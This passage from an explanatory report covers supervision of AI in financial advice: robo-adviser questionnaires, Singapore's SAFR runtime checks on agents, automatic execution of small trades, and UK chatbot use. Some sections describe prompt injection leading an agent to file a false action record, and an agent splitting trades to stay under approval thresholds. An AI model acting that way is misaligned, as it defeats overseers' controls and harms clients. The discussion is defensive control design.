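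The questionnaire has to gather what an interview would, because nobody follows up on the answers. COMPLY, a compliance company, reports that the staff's concerns included whether the questions gather enough information, whether clients can understand them, and what happens when the answers conflict. If a client needed the money for a house in two years but picked the most aggressive portfolio, a human adviser would ask about it. The staff suggested that a website might use a pop-up box to point out the inconsistency.

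The algorithm turns the client's answers into a portfolio. Dorsey & Whitney (2017) explain that firms should test the code adequately and keep monitoring it. Many compliance programmes designed for traditional advisers may be inadequate for this. SEC staff also wanted firms to consider telling clients that an algorithm manages their account and what it does, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers*.

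The firm also has to supervise the portfolios themselves. If a bond fund in the "cautious" portfolio moves into riskier debt, every cautious client will hold a portfolio that is too risky, even if the questionnaire and the code work correctly. But a specialist can check that portfolio for all of them in a single review.

This kind of supervision works because the system is limited and predictable. A questionnaire with eight questions and four answers to each has 65,536 possible sets of answers. Software can test them all overnight, and a specialist can look into any unusual results. The same answers then lead to the same portfolio until somebody changes the code.

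A language model is much harder to supervise this way. Clients can type anything, so no test can cover every case, and nobody can trace a bad recommendation to a faulty line of code.

A firm can avoid some of these supervision problems by giving the model a smaller job. The model could hold the conversation and fill in the questionnaire, the client could confirm the completed form, and fixed rules could pick the portfolio. The firm would then mainly have to test whether the model recorded the answers correctly. But eight questions can't adequately describe the circumstances of a client who is selling a business and supporting a sick parent, so that client needs advice from a person.

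### How Singapore's industry paper checks an agent's actions

Agents need a different approach because they choose their own steps. On July 3, 2026, MAS and eight companies published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act. The companies were Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

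SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026) note that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) predicts that inspectors will ask about it anyway, because earlier MAS papers on AI also began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped supervision. That may well happen, but for now a firm in Singapore answers to MAS's October guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents.

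The paper places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the parts, which work roughly in this order:

1. **Declaring the action.** The agent submits a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what it intends to do, why, and the evidence for it.
2. **Confirming identity.** The system matches the agent to an entry in a register before it evaluates anything else.
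3. **Checking the rules.** The system compares the action with a rulebook that combines the firm's policies, regulation, product rules and the user's own instructions.
4. **Choosing an outcome.** The system denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring (which the paper calls "observe").
5. **Recording the decision.** A log keeps every decision, in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

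In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, Boksic (2026) writes that whether a person gets involved depends on how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A firm has to set its own thresholds for these factors. Unusual actions are the hardest to define, since the system needs a record of normal behaviour to compare them with.

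The paper also criticises how firms escalate decisions now, where a person often gets an email or a dashboard alert with no deadline and no record of what they did. A firm could fix this by sending the person the full envelope and deciding in advance what happens if they don't reply, which for a routine rebalancing should probably be that the trade lapses.

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, takes a similar view in its framework for agents in all sectors. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of this oversight, partly because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

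The log records the envelope, the agent's authority, the rules the system applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each stage took. But the envelope is the agent's own account. Boksic reports that the paper acknowledges that malicious text planted in a document could lead an agent to submit a false but perfectly consistent envelope. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that records this kind of traffic, so it has an interest in the problem. But a firm can address the problem without Treblle by comparing the envelopes with its order system's records at the end of each day.

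According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can have the agent produce the envelope itself, or it can install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer for an agent from an outside vendor, as long as the agent has no other route to the order system.

Companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client engagement. The wealth management agents review documents and write structured assessments for compliance checks, which is very different from trading for clients. SAFR's design is sensible, but an advice firm that used it for rebalancing would have little evidence of how well it works for that task.

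### Letting small trades through without approval

In use E, the invented firm's advisers approve all 500 rebalancings that its agent prepares each week. After a year of good results, the firm considers letting the agent execute the smaller ones without approval. The agent might propose the following trade for a client whose $200,000 portfolio is 61.5% in shares, against a target of 60%. All the figures are invented.

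| Check | Rule for automatic execution | The proposed trade |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 2% of the portfolio | Sells $3,000 of a share fund to buy bonds, or 1.5% |
| Funds | Both on the approved list | Yes |
| Tax | Less than $100 of extra tax | About $40 |
| Authority | The client lets the firm trade without asking | Yes |
| Instructions | Nothing in the client's file conflicts with the trade | Nothing found |

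Ordinary software can do the first four checks. The fifth needs a language model to read the notes in the file.

This trade passes, so it goes through. A $9,000 sale would go to an adviser because it is 4.5% of the portfolio. If an agent that the firm had registered only for pension accounts tried to trade in a taxable account, the system would deny the request. A small trade in an account that had already traded that week might go through with a flag.

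Suppose 425 of the 500 trades pass each week and 75 go to an adviser. Approving all 500 at three minutes each took 25 hours. The firm can now give each of the 75 ten minutes, which takes 12.5 hours, and spend another hour reading a 5% sample of the rest. This saves more than 11 hours a week, and the difficult trades get a better review.

However, the agent now has to be more accurate. The firm accepts a residual error rate of 0.4%, or two wrong trades a week. When advisers caught 60% of errors, an agent that was wrong 1% of the time met that limit. If nobody checks 425 of the trades beforehand, about 4.6 of the same agent's errors would get through each week, assuming errors are equally common in large and small trades. To meet the limit, its error rate would have to fall to about 0.44%. The firm could argue that small wrong trades do less harm and accept more of them, but it should decide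 that before it sees the test results.

The firm's own tiers are another obstacle. Dropping the sign-off for all of E would move it into the top tier, so the firm rates the small trades as a separate use. The 2% cap lowers their impact score from 2 to 1, while autonomy and reliance both rise to 3. Their average score is 2.25, which keeps them in the middle tier. That tier still requires a person to approve trades, so compliance would have to write and defend an exception.

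Local expectations may rule out the change anyway. FINRA suggests keeping agents out of trading systems altogether, and the Hong Kong office would probably have to treat E as high-risk.

### How small trades add up

An exception for small trades is defensible only if the 2% cap really limits the harm, and by itself it doesn't.

Suppose another client has $200,000 and an agreed mix of 40% shares and 60% bonds. The agent misreads a note in the file and starts working towards 70% shares. A single $60,000 trade would go to an adviser. But if the agent moves $3,800 from bonds to shares each week, every trade is 1.9% of the portfolio and passes. Ignoring price changes, shares make up 59% of the portfolio after ten weeks and 70% after 16. If shares then fell by 40% and bonds held steady, the client would lose $56,000 instead of $32,000.

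This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the rules. The firm may have told it to trade in small amounts to limit tax, or its developers may have adjusted it to favour orders that complete quickly. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* describes the general problem that checks on individual steps can miss the risk of the whole sequence.

The 5% sample is a poor defence because it has a 44% chance of missing all 16 trades, and an adviser who did see one would find only a small purchase of an approved fund.

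The firm needs a limit on the total value of trades in an account since an adviser last reviewed it. If the next trade would take that total above 5% of the portfolio, the firm's software sends it to an adviser with a list of the earlier trades. Here the first two trades add up to 3.8% and the third would bring the total to 5.7%, so the adviser sees the problem in the third week.

Only an adviser's review should reset the count toward this limit. If the count restarted every quarter, the agent could still move 20% of the portfolio in a year without review. The software should also add up sales without subtracting later repurchases. Otherwise, an agent that kept selling and rebuying the same fund could run up trading costs while the count stayed near zero.

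The limit shouldn't create much extra work. The firm does 500 rebalancings a week, an average of 1.3 per client a year, so most clients would have their annual meeting with an adviser long before they reached 5%.

The firm can also have its software read the target mix directly from the client's confirmed profile and reject any trade that would move the portfolio away from it. That would have stopped the first trade in this example. It wouldn't help if the profile were wrong, so the firm should have both controls.

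Neither of them would catch a fault that affects many clients once each. If a bad price made one bond fund look too large in 400 portfolios, the agent might sell $3,000 of it from each, or $1.2 million in total, without reaching any client's limit. The firm therefore pauses automatic trading when more than 50 accounts trade the same fund in the same direction in one day. A sharp fall in the market will also trigger this pause, since many portfolios will drift the same way, and someone will have to review and release the trades.

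Managers should also watch the number of escalations. If it drops from 75 a week to 30 without a rule change, the agent might have become better at its job, or it might have started splitting large trades.

### People who ask a general-purpose chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot what to do with their pension has no adviser, approved list or trading limit to protect them. For the Mills Review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults about AI and money. About two thirds used AI for some purpose, but only 16% of those who had recently done a financial task used AI to help with it, mostly to get information or suggestions.

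Mills reports that 75% of AI users trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Only around two in five people could correctly identify how much protection they would have if they used AI for financial advice.

A client of a UK advice firm can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and a compensation scheme may pay if the firm has failed. A chatbot user generally has neither of these protections. One focus group member asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?"

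Fewer people are willing to use an AI the more autonomy it has. In the survey, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations. The share was 30% for an AI that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% for one that acted alone within goals they had set. The products were hypothetical, so these answers are weak evidence of what people would do with real money.

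In the United States, the brokerages Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own AI agents to trade by criteria the customers set. Robinhood's customers can also let an agent spend on a credit card. Customers then have to choose the limits themselves, which was the invented firm's job, and few are likely to think of limiting the running total.

Other financial firms have put their own apps inside ChatGPT. Mills points out that when something goes wrong there, the customer may not know whether the financial firm, the model's developer or the platform is responsible.

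### Where regulation stops, and targeted support

UK financial regulation applies to particular activities, such as advising someone on investments, and the boundary around these activities is called the "perimeter". General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify because they can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Most of the regulated firms that responded to the review worried about unfair competition from AI tools that make tailored recommendations outside the perimeter.

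Mills's first priority recommendation is that the FCA secure and adapt the perimeter. The FCA could do much of this with its existing powers, but the work would also depend on the competition authority, which can address how platforms behave, and on the government, which can clarify the law. The FCA's board and executive decide on the recommendations.

The FCA's November 2026 paper on agentic AI reaches beyond financial firms, but publishing expectations doesn't let the FCA change which activities need authorisation, because legislation defines them. In a June speech quoted by PYMNTS, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, but that some areas would still need detailed rules.

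The UK has also created a regulated service between general information and personal advice. Under the targeted support regime, which began in April 2026, an authorised firm can suggest a course of action designed for a group of people with similar circumstances. The firm doesn't have to assess each person's finances in full, which personal advice would require. For example, a firm might suggest a ready-made investment fund to customers who have a lot of spare cash, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money soon.

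This suits supervision without case-by-case review, because a person can check the group and the suggestion once. If the invented firm's London office had 1,500 such clients, reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 750 hours. Instead, a specialist might spend two days checking the group's definition and the suggestion, and the firm could then monitor those clients' outcomes.

A language model could explain the suggestion and answer questions, but it would need firm limits. If a client mentioned a divorce and the model adapted the suggestion to it, the model would probably be giving personal advice. Targeted support also can't replace the pension transfer specialist for someone like the 58-year-old client, whose decision depends on the details that a suggestion made for a group leaves out.

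### Whether people who can't afford a reviewer should go without

The case against requiring human review of all AI advice is that most people have no adviser. Only 9% of UK adults get financial advice each year. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% hold three quarters or more of it in cash. Mills thinks AI agents could help people who lack the time or confidence to manage their money, without their having to become experts. Simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues offer some support, since the AI's advice was closer to economic theory than what people did by themselves. Mandatory review would add a cost that hardly matters to someone with £500,000 but could put off someone with £5,000.

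The case for human review is that, without it, the client is harmed by the model's mistakes. Debt advisers told the review that some people had first asked a general-purpose AI and received incorrect information. The advisers then had to steer them back to a safer course, which is difficult because false information can keep influencing people after it is corrected. Mills also warns that an AI service may look neutral when its owner has designed it to increase sales.

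Cheap advice may not reach the people who need it most. In the survey, 24% said nothing would encourage them to use AI to manage their money, and they tended to be older and on lower incomes. Only 11% of AI users paid for a tool, so if paid tools are better, people with less money may get worse advice.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A thousand people each have £10,000 in a low-interest savings account. An AI service moves 980 of them to a better account, and each gains £300 a year. It puts the other 20 into an unsuitable investment, and each loses £5,000. Human review costs £50 per person and catches 70% of the errors.

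| | Without review | With review, if everyone still uses the service |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain £300 | 980 | 994 |
| People who lose £5,000 | 20 | 6 |
| Cost of review | £0 | £50,000 |
| Net gain in the first year | £194,000 | £218,200 |

Review makes the group better off if everyone keeps using the service. But if the £50 fee deters more than about 110 of the thousand people, and they leave their money where it was, the group does better without review. So the two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often the model is wrong and how many people a fee would deter. The case for review is much stronger for decisions like giving up a pension, where a mistake could cost £70,000.

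The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Even with review, six people lose £5,000 each, and compensation would help them more than another check would. If the service charged everyone £100 instead of the £50 review fee, it could repay all 20 losses in full, and it would have a reason to make fewer mistakes. That fee would put some people off too. But the objection that unreviewed advice moves the risk to clients applies mostly to advice that nobody is liable for, and a regulated firm can offer automated advice and still be liable for it. If a chatbot's terms tell users not to rely on it for financial advice, anyone who does so anyway bears the whole loss.
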